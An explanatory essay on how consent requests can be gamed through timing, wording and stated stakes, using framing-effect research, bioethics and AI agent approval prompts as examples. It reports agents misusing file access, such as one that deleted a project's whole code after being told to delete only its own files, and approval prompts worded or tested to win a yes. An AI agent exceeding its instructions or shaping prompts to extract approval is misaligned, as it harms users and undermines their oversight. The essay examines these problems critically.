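# Can requests for consent be gamed? How timing, wording and stated stakes change the answer

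## What is a request for consent, and when is it gamed?

A request for consent is a question that one party asks another before doing something the other has a right to refuse. A surgeon asks before operating, a police officer before searching a car without a warrant, and a website before storing a tracking cookie. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a person's computer or accounts, now ask before they run a command or send a message. The asker may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, and the respondent is the person whose yes or no should settle the matter. In nearly all these settings the asker also writes the question, which gives the asker some power over the answer.

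Suppose a coding agent's user wants to free some disk space, and the agent finds a folder called "old exports" with about 4,000 files in it. To ask whether it may delete the folder, the agent displays an approval prompt, a message in which an agent shows a proposed action and waits for a person to allow or deny it.

The agent, or the company that built it, controls when that prompt appears. It could come at the start as one item in a plan, at the moment of deletion, or as the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval mechanisms across agents, reports that Google's Gemini CLI asks before every action in its restricted mode, while the coding agent Devin asks for approval of a whole plan and then again for the finished code. The asker also controls the wording. "Delete 4,000 files?", "Clean up old exports?"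 and the bare command can all describe the same act. Finally, the asker chooses which stakes to mention. It may all be true that deletion frees 12 gigabytes, that the disk will be full by tonight, that nobody has opened the files since March, and that there is no backup, but a prompt has room for only one or two of these facts.

The folder is invented, but the situation is common enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. One user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Of the reports that made clear whether the data could be recovered, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. The reports are mostly complaints and security findings that people chose to post, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents go wrong. They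 are better evidence about permission prompts, which typically show a command but not what it will do to the files. In one demonstration, a request to OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file produced a prompt containing a dense multi-part script and an option never to be asked about that kind of command again. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wrote the prompt to mislead.

A surgeon has the same choices when she asks a patient for consent. She can ask in clinic weeks ahead or on the morning of the operation, quote the survival rate or the death rate, and stress the dangers of leaving the disease untreated or not mention them.

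### What a yes does, and what it needs

Consent changes what the asker may do. It turns "a trespass into a dinner party", as the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd puts it in a line quoted in *Flawed Consent*. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) gives the example of a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to borrow someone's car. If the owner says yes, the owner waives a right that the traveller not take the car, so taking it no longer wrongs the owner in the way it would have. Taking it may still be wrong overall, for example because the trip is unimportant and the owner's family will be stuck for days. Philosophers therefore say that consent makes the act *pro tanto* permissible, meaning permissible as far as that one right is concerned.

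Not every yes has this effect. Valid consent is a yes that does, one that makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the respondent. Bioethics has the most developed account of what validity takes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the usual conditions:

- **Disclosure.** The asker has told the respondent what bears on the decision. This cannot mean every fact, so the law has used three yardsticks: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would.
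- **Understanding.** The respondent has taken the information in. Disclosure does not guarantee it, and a form that lists every serious risk can grow too long for anyone to follow.
- **Voluntariness.** The respondent is free to refuse, without threats or comparable pressure.
- **Competence.** The respondent is able to make a decision of this kind at all. An unconscious patient is not, and someone else, or an earlier directive, has to stand in.

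Timing affects these conditions as much as content does. *The Belmont Report* (1979), a statement of research ethics that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes, warns that a rapid or disorganised presentation, or too little time to think or chance to ask questions, can damage a person's ability to choose. A researcher could disclose every required item and still damage that ability by rushing the person.

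How strictly the conditions apply depends on what the asker plans to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the case for a demanding consent process is stronger when an intervention is riskier, has more impact or touches on a more private matter; a busy nurse need not explain the remote risks of a blood draw at length to each patient. By the same reasoning, an agent need not explain much before it renames a file, but it should explain more before it deletes 4,000 files that have no backup.

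The asker's control of the wording matters so much because a person consents to an act *under a certain description*, and the asker usually supplies that description. Zhong and colleagues point out that a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, yet approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A user who clicks "allow" has agreed to run a setup script, but it is much less clear whether she has agreed to what the code then does to her files.

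### Where gaming begins

A person games a request for consent by choosing its features to raise the chance of a yes, whether or not the respondent would want the act. Suppose a surgeon notices that more patients agree to an operation when he says that 90% survive it than when he says that 10% die. (Some evidence suggests that patients do respond this way, an example of a framing effect.) If he therefore quotes the survival figure to everyone, including patients for whom the operation may not be worth the risk, he is gaming the request, even though the figure is true.

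Philosophers usually describe this sort of influence by comparing it with related kinds, which *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) lists as rational persuasion, deception and coercion. An agent that states in its prompt that a backup of the folder exists, when none does, has made a false statement, which would be a lie if a person had written it knowingly. A police officer who threatens to arrest a driver on an invented charge unless she opens the boot is coercing her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take coercion to be roughly a threat to leave a person much worse off, if she refuses, than she is now or ought to be. A surgeon who shows a patient the scan, explains why waiting would make the tumour harder to remove, and would have advised against surgery had the scan been clear, is persuading her honestly.

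A request for consent can be gamed without a false statement or a threat. Gaming also differs from honest persuasion in what determines how the asker makes the request. An honest surgeon who uses a patient's scan to argue for an operation has a weaker argument when the operation is a worse idea, whereas a survival figure sounds just as reassuring to a patient who should decline.

*The Belmont Report* says that nobody can state exactly where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Bioethicists disagree about mild cases, such as a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make it sound better. So calling a request gamed does not settle whether the resulting consent is valid.

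One objection to drawing the line at the asker's choice is that some influence is unavoidable, so it is unclear what is wrong with choosing which influence to have. A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate, for example, still has to give one of them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't justify deliberately bumping a rival for the same job out of the door to make him late for the interview. It seems right that unavoidable effects do not license deliberate use of them, but this still leaves plenty of innocent influence. If a surgeon quotes survival rates because her hospital's leaflet does, she influences her patients without gaming their consent.

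Most definitions of manipulation describe something a person does on purpose. Gaming is a wider idea because it can also result from an optimisation process. A company might show half its users one version of a prompt and half another, keep whichever version more people accept, and repeat this every month. Even if nobody at the company thinks about exploiting anyone, it will end up with wording selected only because it got more people to say yes.

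Even without such a process, good intentions may not be enough. *Consent across power differentials*, an informal online essay, asks the reader to imagine a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and say in different settings. She can shift, "even inadvertently", whatever sign she uses to check that she is respecting the child's wishes. An accidental shift is not gaming, because she did not choose anything to produce it. But once she knows which setting produces which answer, it is hard to see what a neutral choice of setting would be.

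### Why the share of yeses is a poor measure

A request for consent isn't necessarily good because most people accept it. Askers can easily count acceptances, and a high share looks like satisfaction, but it can be misleading, as a small invented example shows.

An agent proposes 200 acts. If the respondent understood each one properly, she would want only 100 of them. The developer tries two versions of the approval prompt.

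| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted acts approved (of 100) | 90 | 97 |
| Unwanted acts approved (of 100) | 20 | 60 |
| Share of yeses | 55% | 78.5% |
| Wanted acts refused | 10 | 3 |
| Answers that match what she wants (of 200) | 170 (85%) | 137 (68.5%) |

Version B gets far more consent, but it is the worse request because it lets through seven more acts that the user wants and forty more that she doesn't. To prefer it, she would have to think that wrongly refusing an act is more than about 5.7 times as bad as wrongly approving one (40 divided by 7). That could be true for some trivial actions, but it is an odd view to take of deleting files, because the agent can ask again after a mistaken refusal but may be unable to restore a folder deleted after a mistaken approval.

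The trouble is that the share of yeses mixes separate quantities. Write *w* for the fraction of proposed acts that the respondent wants, *a* for the rate at which she approves wanted acts, and *u* for the rate at which she approves unwanted ones. Then

share of yeses = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *u*

and very different requests can give the same total. A perverse prompt that got a yes to 20 of the wanted acts and 90 of the unwanted ones would also score 55%, exactly like version A. The share also moves when the request does not. If the agent became better at its job, so that she wanted 180 of its 200 proposals, version A with unchanged approval rates would collect 162 yeses to wanted acts and 4 to unwanted ones. That is 83%, more than version B managed, and the prompt is the same as before.

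Two error rates together describe the request: the share of unwanted acts that the respondent approves (*u*) and the share of wanted acts that she refuses (1 − *a*). Both are needed, because a prompt so alarming that people refuse everything has no unwanted approvals. For this reason, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used two measures to compare approval prompts for AI agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They measured the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of requests that people approved although they should have refused, and the share of legitimate requests that people approved.

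Their data include a real comparison like the one between versions A and B. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve proposed actions, half of which broke restrictions that the agent's user had set. With a conventional prompt that gave a short description, people said yes 176 times out of 240 (73%), and 68.3% of their answers were correct. With a fuller interface, which showed the user's original restriction beside a statement of the combined effect of the agent's steps, people said yes 132 times out of 240 (55%), and 80.8% of their answers were correct. A developer who chose the prompt that got more yeses would have kept the conventional one. The size of the gap is uncertain because each interface had only twenty unpaid participants and the researchers did not register the analysis in advance. The conventional prompt was also uninformative rather than gamed, so the comparison is evidence about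 using yeses as a measure, not about the effect of deliberate tactics.

Hossain and colleagues could calculate both error rates because they had written the scenarios and knew which requests broke the rules. A company running an agent doesn't know this. Its logs record who clicked "allow", but to find out which of those people would have wanted the act, the company needs other evidence, such as later complaints, reversals, or answers to a second request with a fuller description.

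## How much does wording change the answer?

One way to test whether wording changes an answer is to offer two similar groups the same choice in different but equivalent words. If the groups choose differently, the difference is called a framing effect. Psychologists have published hundreds of papers on framing effects since the early 1980s. Most of them concern imaginary choices rather than real requests for consent, so they are better evidence about how people react to wording than about how often a particular consent form misleads people.

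### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that under the first programme "200 people will be saved", while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, "400 people will die", while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the second.

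No student saw both versions, so the experiment did not observe anyone switching, but the results do give a minimum for how many would have. If the groups were alike, 72% of either group would choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% would when they read about deaths. Even if everyone in the 22% is also in the 72%, the remaining 50% would choose the certain programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second, so at least half of the students would change their answer with the wording. The share could be as high as 94%, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. With groups of this size, the 50-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

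Suppose a health official had needed each student's permission for the programme with the certain outcome, and the students had treated her request as the same choice they faced in the experiment. With the first wording, 72 in every 100 would have said yes. At least 50 of those 72 would have refused under the second wording. Their consent is frame-dependent, meaning that they would have withheld it under another equally informative description. The experiment can't show whether such consent is valid.

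The experiment also doesn't show which group chose better. Tversky and Kahneman think people want their preferences not to depend on wording, but normally don't realize another wording exists and often don't know how to resolve the conflict once they see it.

### Prospect theory

On average, both programmes save 200 people. Someone who cared only about the average would have no preference under either wording, so the students must have been evaluating the outcomes in some other way. Tversky and Kahneman explain the results with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, a person judges each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people die, and "die" suggests one at which nobody does.

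The person then values the gains and losses along a curve that flattens as either gets larger. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels bigger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120, and the same goes for losses. The curve is steeper for losses, so losing a sum feels worse than winning it feels good.

The 1981 paper describes the shape of the curve without giving a formula. A commonly used one values a gain of *x* at *x*^0.88 and a loss of *x* at −2.25 × *x*^0.88. With these numbers, and with probabilities taken at face value, the disease problem works out as follows:

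| | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Described by lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 |
| Described by deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 = −417.7 |

The certain programme has the higher value in the first row, and the gamble has the higher (less negative) value in the second. The flattening alone causes this reversal. Saving 600 people feels only about 2.6 times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of it isn't worth giving up a certain 200. Likewise, 600 deaths feel only about 1.4 times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 seems less bad than a certain 400. Any exponent between 0 and 1 gives the same reversal, and an exponent of exactly 1 gives a tie in both rows. People's dislike of losses doesn't contribute, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both entries in the second row and so can't change their order.

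The full theory also replaces stated probabilities with "decision weights". People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. According to Tversky and Kahneman, this underweighting also makes a certain gain more attractive and a certain loss more repellent.

Suppose the certain programme saved some number other than 200 people while the gamble stayed the same. Under the formula, wording would change the choice only if that number were between 173 and 221. The formula would favour the gamble under both wordings if the number were lower, and the certain programme if it were higher. These cut-offs describe an imaginary person with exactly these parameters, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves call the theory approximate and incomplete. Still, it suggests that wording matters most to people who find the options nearly equal, and that an asker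 who can change only the wording will have trouble getting a yes from someone with a strong reason to refuse.

People weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so it matters whether the wording presents a difference as a loss or as a forgone gain. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a debate over whether shops could pass on the cost of processing credit cards. Credit-card industry representatives asked that any price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The customer pays the same either way, but people are less willing to accept a surcharge than to forgo a discount.

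An asker can also divide one decision into several. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two choices at once. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the certain gain. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Nearly three-quarters of the students made both popular choices, which add up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options add up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 however the gamble turns out. When another 86 students saw the options added up, all of them chose the better pair. In a version with smaller amounts, some of which the researchers paid out, 60% still chose the worse pair.

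Comparing the two descriptions shows which answer is the mistake here, unlike in the disease problem. A user who approves an AI agent's steps one at a time is in a similar position to the first group of students, because each step can look reasonable even when the steps together do not.

### Cancer treatment and the word "forbid"

Of the classic experiments, the one by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) most closely resembles a surgeon's request for consent. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, they asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients live, and others read how many die. Each cell in the following table gives the figure from the survival wording, then its equivalent in the death wording.

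| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive / dead just after treatment | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Alive / dead after one year | 68 / 32 | 77 / 23 |
| Alive / dead after five years | 34 / 66 | 22 / 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read the survival figures, and 44% did when they read the death figures. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by saying that radiation's advantage seems larger when it is described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than as raising survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients.

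The choice was hard because surgery was better after five years but worse before then, and wording should have the most influence on hard choices like this. The participants were also only imagining that they had cancer. A real patient may have weeks to think and a doctor to question, and the experiment can't show how much of the 26-point gap would remain under those conditions.

Surgery also gained support when the researchers named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, although a name gives a patient information that the figures leave out. A similar problem affects an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in which people considered a hypothetical vaccine that halved the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when the researchers described it as working in half of all cases than when they described it as fully effective against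 one of two equally common strains. The reduction in risk is the same, but the second description also gives a reason for it.

Survey researchers have found large effects from changing a single verb. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* recounts a 1941 study by Rugg in which 75% of one group said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% of another group said it should forbid them. If the two groups were alike, about 25% of people would allow the speeches, 54% would forbid them, and 21% would do neither.

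In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz tested the idea that these in-between people are indifferent and say no to whichever question they get. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported it. On this account, they don't want a ban and don't want to give their approval either, so they are not contradicting themselves, though the students in the disease problem may have been.

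Someone requesting consent has to decide how to interpret the answers of people who are indifferent. If requests worked as Rugg's survey did, asking "Do you agree to this?" would get permission from 25% of people, while asking "Do you object?" and treating a no as permission would get it from 46%. The second approach counts indifferent people as consenting, but not caring enough to forbid something isn't the same as agreeing to it. This extrapolates from opinion polls, where respondents give up no rights by answering, and people may be more careful when asked to allow a speech on their own property.

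Indifference may not be the whole explanation. Ten experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) indicate that people with similar attitudes express them differently on "forbid" and "allow" questions. One reason is that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, so people with moderate views tend to answer no. Holleman also found that answers to "allow" questions have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, so they measure attitudes less uniformly. This complicates requests for consent, since most requests for permission are "allow" questions.

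The verb can also affect how people weigh arguments before they answer. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three Polish experiments, with 655 participants in total, that presented arguments for and against things such as genetically modified crops and barbecues in public parks. People considering whether to forbid something shifted more towards the view opposite their original one than people considering whether to allow it. In one experiment, the people considering whether to forbid something also judged the two sides' arguments more evenly.

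### How reliable the effects are, and when they shrink

Other researchers have replicated both the disease problem and the forbid/allow difference. In *Investigating variation in replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues tested 13 psychological effects, including these two, on 6,344 people in 36 separate samples. Ten effects replicated consistently. The three that did not were about other things, such as whether seeing a flag makes people more conservative. How well an effect replicated depended more on the effect itself than on who took part or where.

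These effects appear reliably, but their size varies much more. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports that Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, found a reliable effect in experiments on gains and losses, with a size that depends on the design of the task. For the forbid/allow difference, *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, a meta-analysis of experiments since 1940, reports an effect that is "quite large" on average but varies hugely between questions, partly because of the complexity of the issue. A hospital would therefore have to test its own leaflet to find out how much it shifts decisions, because the effect may not be close to the 50 points in the disease problem or the 26 in the cancer study.

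The size of the effect depends partly on how much of each outcome the description mentions. In the original disease problem, the description of the certain programme gives only half of its result. One group reads only that 200 people will be saved, and the other reads only that 400 will die. The gamble's description gives both of its possible results in both versions. The two versions therefore differ both in whether the wording concerns gains or losses and in whether it mentions the good or the bad half of the certain programme's result.

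DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, varied gain or loss wording separately from which sides of each option were described. According to a poster by DeKay (2024), the descriptions of the certain option and the gamble could each mention the option's good side, its bad side or both. That gave nine combinations in gain wording and nine in loss wording, and each participant made four choices within one of these 18 combinations. The prediction was that the gamble would be most attractive when its description mentioned only its good side and the certain option's description mentioned only its bad side.

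The mismatch explained part of the classic effect. A smaller effect remained when both descriptions were complete, but only 97 people had faced that comparison, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who roughly matched the US population. The results, published in 2026, showed that the effect persisted among the 477 who chose between complete descriptions. An asker who states both halves of an outcome can therefore expect the wording to have less influence, but still some.

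These experiments also bear on fuzzy-trace theory, a rival to prospect theory. It holds that people reduce the options to a rough gist, such as "some people are saved" against "either some are saved or nobody is", and choose between those. This would explain why leaving out parts of the descriptions can matter so much. Dou and DeKay (2019), in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, reanalysed earlier comparisons and found only a small, statistically uncertain framing effect once they controlled for gist. In their larger follow-up study of 949 participants, gist had a large effect, but a large framing effect remained. Gist seems to explain part of the framing effect, though probably not all of it.

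More information might also weaken the effect. Chandramouli and Gernand studied this with 198 Penn State students, who made 792 decisions. In each of four scenarios, the students chose between keeping a third of something for certain and a gamble that would keep all of it or none. The disease outbreak and reserve fund scenarios were worded as gains, and the storm and wildfire scenarios as losses. Before choosing, the students could open up to four cards with details such as cost and timing. They picked the safe option in 67% of the gain-worded decisions and 56% of the loss-worded ones.

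| Cards opened | Safe option, gain wording | Safe option, loss wording | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 (−6 to 17) |

Students who read more seemed less affected by the wording, but their reading may not be the reason. The gain-worded scenarios always came first, and no topic appeared in both wordings, so even the 19-point gap might partly reflect the topic or the order. The students also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer as the survey went on. They opened at most one card in 28% of the early, gain-worded decisions and in 54% of the later, loss-worded ones. Students who still read all four cards at the end were probably more careful than average to begin with.

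The cards were not neutral either. Most of the details counted against the gamble, which could close the gap by pushing people towards the safe option without making them any less sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand accept that the student data can't show that information reduces framing, and they describe the evidence for any difference between light and heavy readers as weak. (They also tested six language models, all of which chose the safe option less often under loss wording when they could open no cards.)

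An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that the wording works by changing what people look for. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger tracked which information people opened in the disease problem and found the same search pattern under both wordings even where the choices differed, so people apparently read the same things but judged them differently.

### When the choice of words is a clue

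Sher and McKenzie argue in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006) that two wordings can tell a respondent different things even if neither can be true without the other, contrary to what has been assumed so far. For them, two descriptions carry the same information only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. That condition often fails, because speakers tend to describe things by what has increased compared with some reference point. A surgeon whose hospital has raised its survival rate from 80% to 90% will naturally say that 90% of patients survive. One whose hospital's death rate has risen from 5% to 10% is more likely to say that 10% die. Both statements are true of both hospitals today, but a patient who feels more confident after hearing the first is responding to a real clue in the surgeon's choice of words.

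If so, at least some framing effects are reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman argue that framing effects are irrational by appealing to invariance, the principle that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, see them as descriptions of the same problem. But a patient who takes the surgeon's words as a clue could deny, even after reflection, that the two descriptions present the same problem.

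This account fits survival and death rates better than it fits the disease problem, but it may partly explain that result too. The statement that 200 people will be saved doesn't strictly specify what happens to the other 400, and a reader might hope that a few of them survive. Chandramouli and Gernand raise a similar doubt about their own outbreak scenario. DeKay's replication limits how much this ambiguity can explain, since the effect persisted when the descriptions were complete. It doesn't rule out the broader account, because a speaker who states what happens to both groups still chooses whether to talk of saving or dying. A sharper test would be to tell participants that a coin toss had picked the wording. Anyone who had been treating the wording as a clue should then ignore it, so any remaining effect would need another explanation.

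How much someone can learn from a request's wording depends on how the asker chose it, so a gamed request is very different from an ordinary one. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half are at hospitals where an operation goes better than usual and half are at hospitals where it goes worse. Surgeons who aren't trying to influence anyone quote the survival figure to 80 patients at the better hospitals and 40 at the worse ones. A patient who hears that figure has a two-in-three chance (80 out of 120) of being at a better hospital, so she is right to be encouraged.

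Now suppose that every surgeon has learned that the survival figure gets more yeses and quotes it to everyone. A patient who hears it has only an even chance of being at a better hospital, the same as before the surgeon spoke. If it still encourages her as much as it once would have, she is making an understandable mistake, because she is trusting a clue that used to be good. If only half the surgeons at each kind of hospital do this, 90 patients at better hospitals and 70 at worse ones hear the survival figure, so a patient who hears it has a 56% chance of being at a better hospital. The death figure stays as informative as before for as long as anyone uses it, because only surgeons who aren't gaming the request quote it. Three-quarters of the patients who hear it are at worse hospitals.

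Sher and McKenzie's account can show that a respondent was sensible to let the wording affect her, but it doesn't excuse an asker who chose the wording to produce that effect. The industry that wanted "discount" instead of "surcharge" was relying on customers to infer that the higher price was the normal one. Customers who knew who had chosen the word, and why, could in principle have ignored the hint. Someone reading a consent form or a cookie banner usually knows neither. If the company kept whichever version of the banner got the most yeses, she can't learn anything from its wording.

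## How do the stated stakes change the answer?

A drug that cuts someone's risk of a disease from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 halves the risk. That is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, so doctors would have to give the drug to 1,000 people to prevent one case. These descriptions are all accurate, but "half the risk" sounds like a much better reason to take the drug than "0.1 percentage points".

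Doctors call the 50% a relative risk reduction, because it compares the fall in risk with the original risk. The fall of 0.1 percentage points is the absolute risk reduction, the original risk minus the new one. The 1,000 is the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction. The table gives all three for this drug and for a second drug that prevents a common disease.

| | Rare disease | Common disease |
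|---|---|---|
| Risk without / with the drug | 2 / 1 in 1,000 | 200 / 100 in 1,000 |
| Relative risk reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.1 points | 10 points |
| Number needed to treat | 1,000 | 10 |

If two drugs each halve the risk of a disease, and one disease is 100 times as common as the other, the drug for the common disease prevents 100 times as many cases per 1,000 people who take it. People who know only that a drug halves a risk can't work out how large the risk was, whereas a patient who knows that 90% of people survive an operation can work out that 10% die. So someone who asks for consent and gives only the relative figure is withholding a fact as well as choosing a description.

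Relative risk reductions persuade people more than absolute ones. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies, found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.66 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81). If people's ratings follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of those who see the relative figure find the treatment more persuasive than the average person who sees the absolute one. The gap between relative figures and numbers needed to treat was almost the same, and health professionals responded much as consumers did. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a review of over 100 studies, also found that relative differences influence people more.

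*What do we know about communicating risk?* describes a study in which people with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction. But 23% refused when they saw the absolute reduction, 32% when they saw the number needed to treat and 56% when they saw their own probability of benefiting. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, cite an experiment in which 94% of doctors called a drug effective when they read the relative fall in deaths, compared with 68% of those who read that deaths fell by 2 percentage points. However, none of the comparisons in the Cochrane review measured what people later did, so the effect of wording on real treatment decisions could be smaller.

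Cochrane leaves open which format helps people choose what suits their own values. But a good reason not to give relative figures alone is that a patient can't use them to weigh a benefit against a harm. Suppose the drug for the rare disease also causes a serious side effect in 3 of every 1,000 people who take it. A doctor could truthfully say that it cuts the risk of disease by 50% and adds a 0.3% risk of the side effect. The benefit would sound much larger than the harm, even though the drug harms three people for each one it helps.

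### What people assume when a figure is missing

Farmer and colleagues tested how readers of a real BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment estimate absolute risks they haven't been given. Some readers saw that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others saw that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The researchers then asked some of those who had seen only the 50% figure to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were close, at 17 and 9, but 97% of them got the figures wrong. Their guesses for the higher risk were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to recall them.

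For this story, readers given only the relative figure had to guess the absolute risks, and they made larger errors than readers who could remember them. Their guesses were scattered around the truth instead of leaning to one side. That might not hold for a rare disease, because people tend to overestimate small risks, and anyone who overestimates the original risk will also overestimate the benefit of halving it. Readers found the two versions equally interesting and about equally easy to follow, so an asker can't easily claim to have left out the absolute risks for clarity.

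Drug advertisers do leave out absolute reductions. In one sample of 130 advertisements included in *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, 29 gave a relative reduction and none gave an absolute one. In another sample of 174, 13 gave a relative reduction and none gave an absolute one. These counts don't show why the companies chose relative figures, but we would expect this pattern if they kept whatever sold best.

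Even a disclaimer can mislead people about their chance of benefiting from a trial. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an online experiment in which Kim and colleagues showed 584 people a consent form for a hypothetical trial of a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. One version included the words "there is some but very small chance that you might benefit". The other used the disclaimer "it is not guaranteed you will benefit". People who read the disclaimer gave a higher estimate of their chance of improving, presumably because people don't usually describe a very unlikely outcome as "not guaranteed". They were also slightly more willing to join the trial, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

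### What the asker says about refusing

An asker can also describe what will happen if the respondent says no. Survey researchers have tested this when asking permission to link people's answers to official records. *Obtaining Record Linkage Consent* (Sakshaug, Wolter and Kreuter, 2015) describes an experiment on voters in Maryland. At the end of a telephone interview, some heard that their answers would be "a lot more valuable" if the researchers could link them to public voting records. Others heard that their answers would be "much less valuable" if the researchers couldn't. The consent rate was 10 percentage points higher in the second group.

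The voters had just spent time answering questions, so they may not have wanted that effort to go to waste. To test this explanation, Sakshaug and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,521 German construction workers and put the request in the middle of the interview. With some workers, the interviewer talked about the usefulness of the answers they had already given, and with others, the usefulness of the answers still to come.

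| Share who consented | Answers more useful if they agree | Answers less useful if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answers already given | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Answers still to come | 93.9% | 89.6% |

Mentioning the cost of refusal made no clear difference overall. It seems to have lowered consent for answers workers had not yet given, and this is the only statistically significant difference. Consent had little room to rise, since about 92% of the workers consented and only a quarter of those the researchers tried to interview had taken part.

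Talking about losses also did worse in a trial about lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws spinal fluid through a needle in the lower back. According to *Education and Message Framing Increase Willingness to Undergo Research Lumbar Puncture*, 49% of people who read about gains changed their answer and agreed to let researchers contact them about studies involving the procedure. Only 37% of those who read about losses did. (They were agreeing to a conversation, which is a much smaller thing than agreeing to the needle.)

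So there is no general rule that warning people about the consequences of refusing produces more yeses. But an asker can still game the request by testing both versions on its own users and keeping the one that gets more yeses.

In these experiments, most of the harm from refusing fell on the researchers. When it would fall on the respondent, it matters who would cause it. A surgeon who says that a tumour will grow without an operation is making a forecast. A police officer who says that a driver will sit at the roadside for three hours unless she opens the boot may be making a threat, if he would be keeping her there. Both statements may accurately describe what will happen if the person refuses.

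### Deadlines and missing alternatives

The consequences of refusing also depend on the respondent's other options. Take the agent from the first section, which asks to delete a folder of old exports and can truthfully add that the disk will be full by tonight. If emptying the recycling bin would free just as much space, the user loses almost nothing by refusing. But a prompt that mentions only the folder and the full disk may lead her to compare deleting the folder with running out of space, when she should be comparing it with emptying the bin.

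A claim of urgency removes the option of waiting. Suppose an offer has a 60% chance of gaining someone $100 and a 40% chance of costing her $100, and she could find out which by tomorrow. Accepting now is worth $20 on average ($60 minus $40). Waiting is worth $60, because she would accept only if she learned that she would gain. If the asker tells her that the offer ends today and she believes it, she compares $20 with nothing and accepts. If the deadline was false, it cost her $40 on average, even though she reasoned correctly from what she believed.

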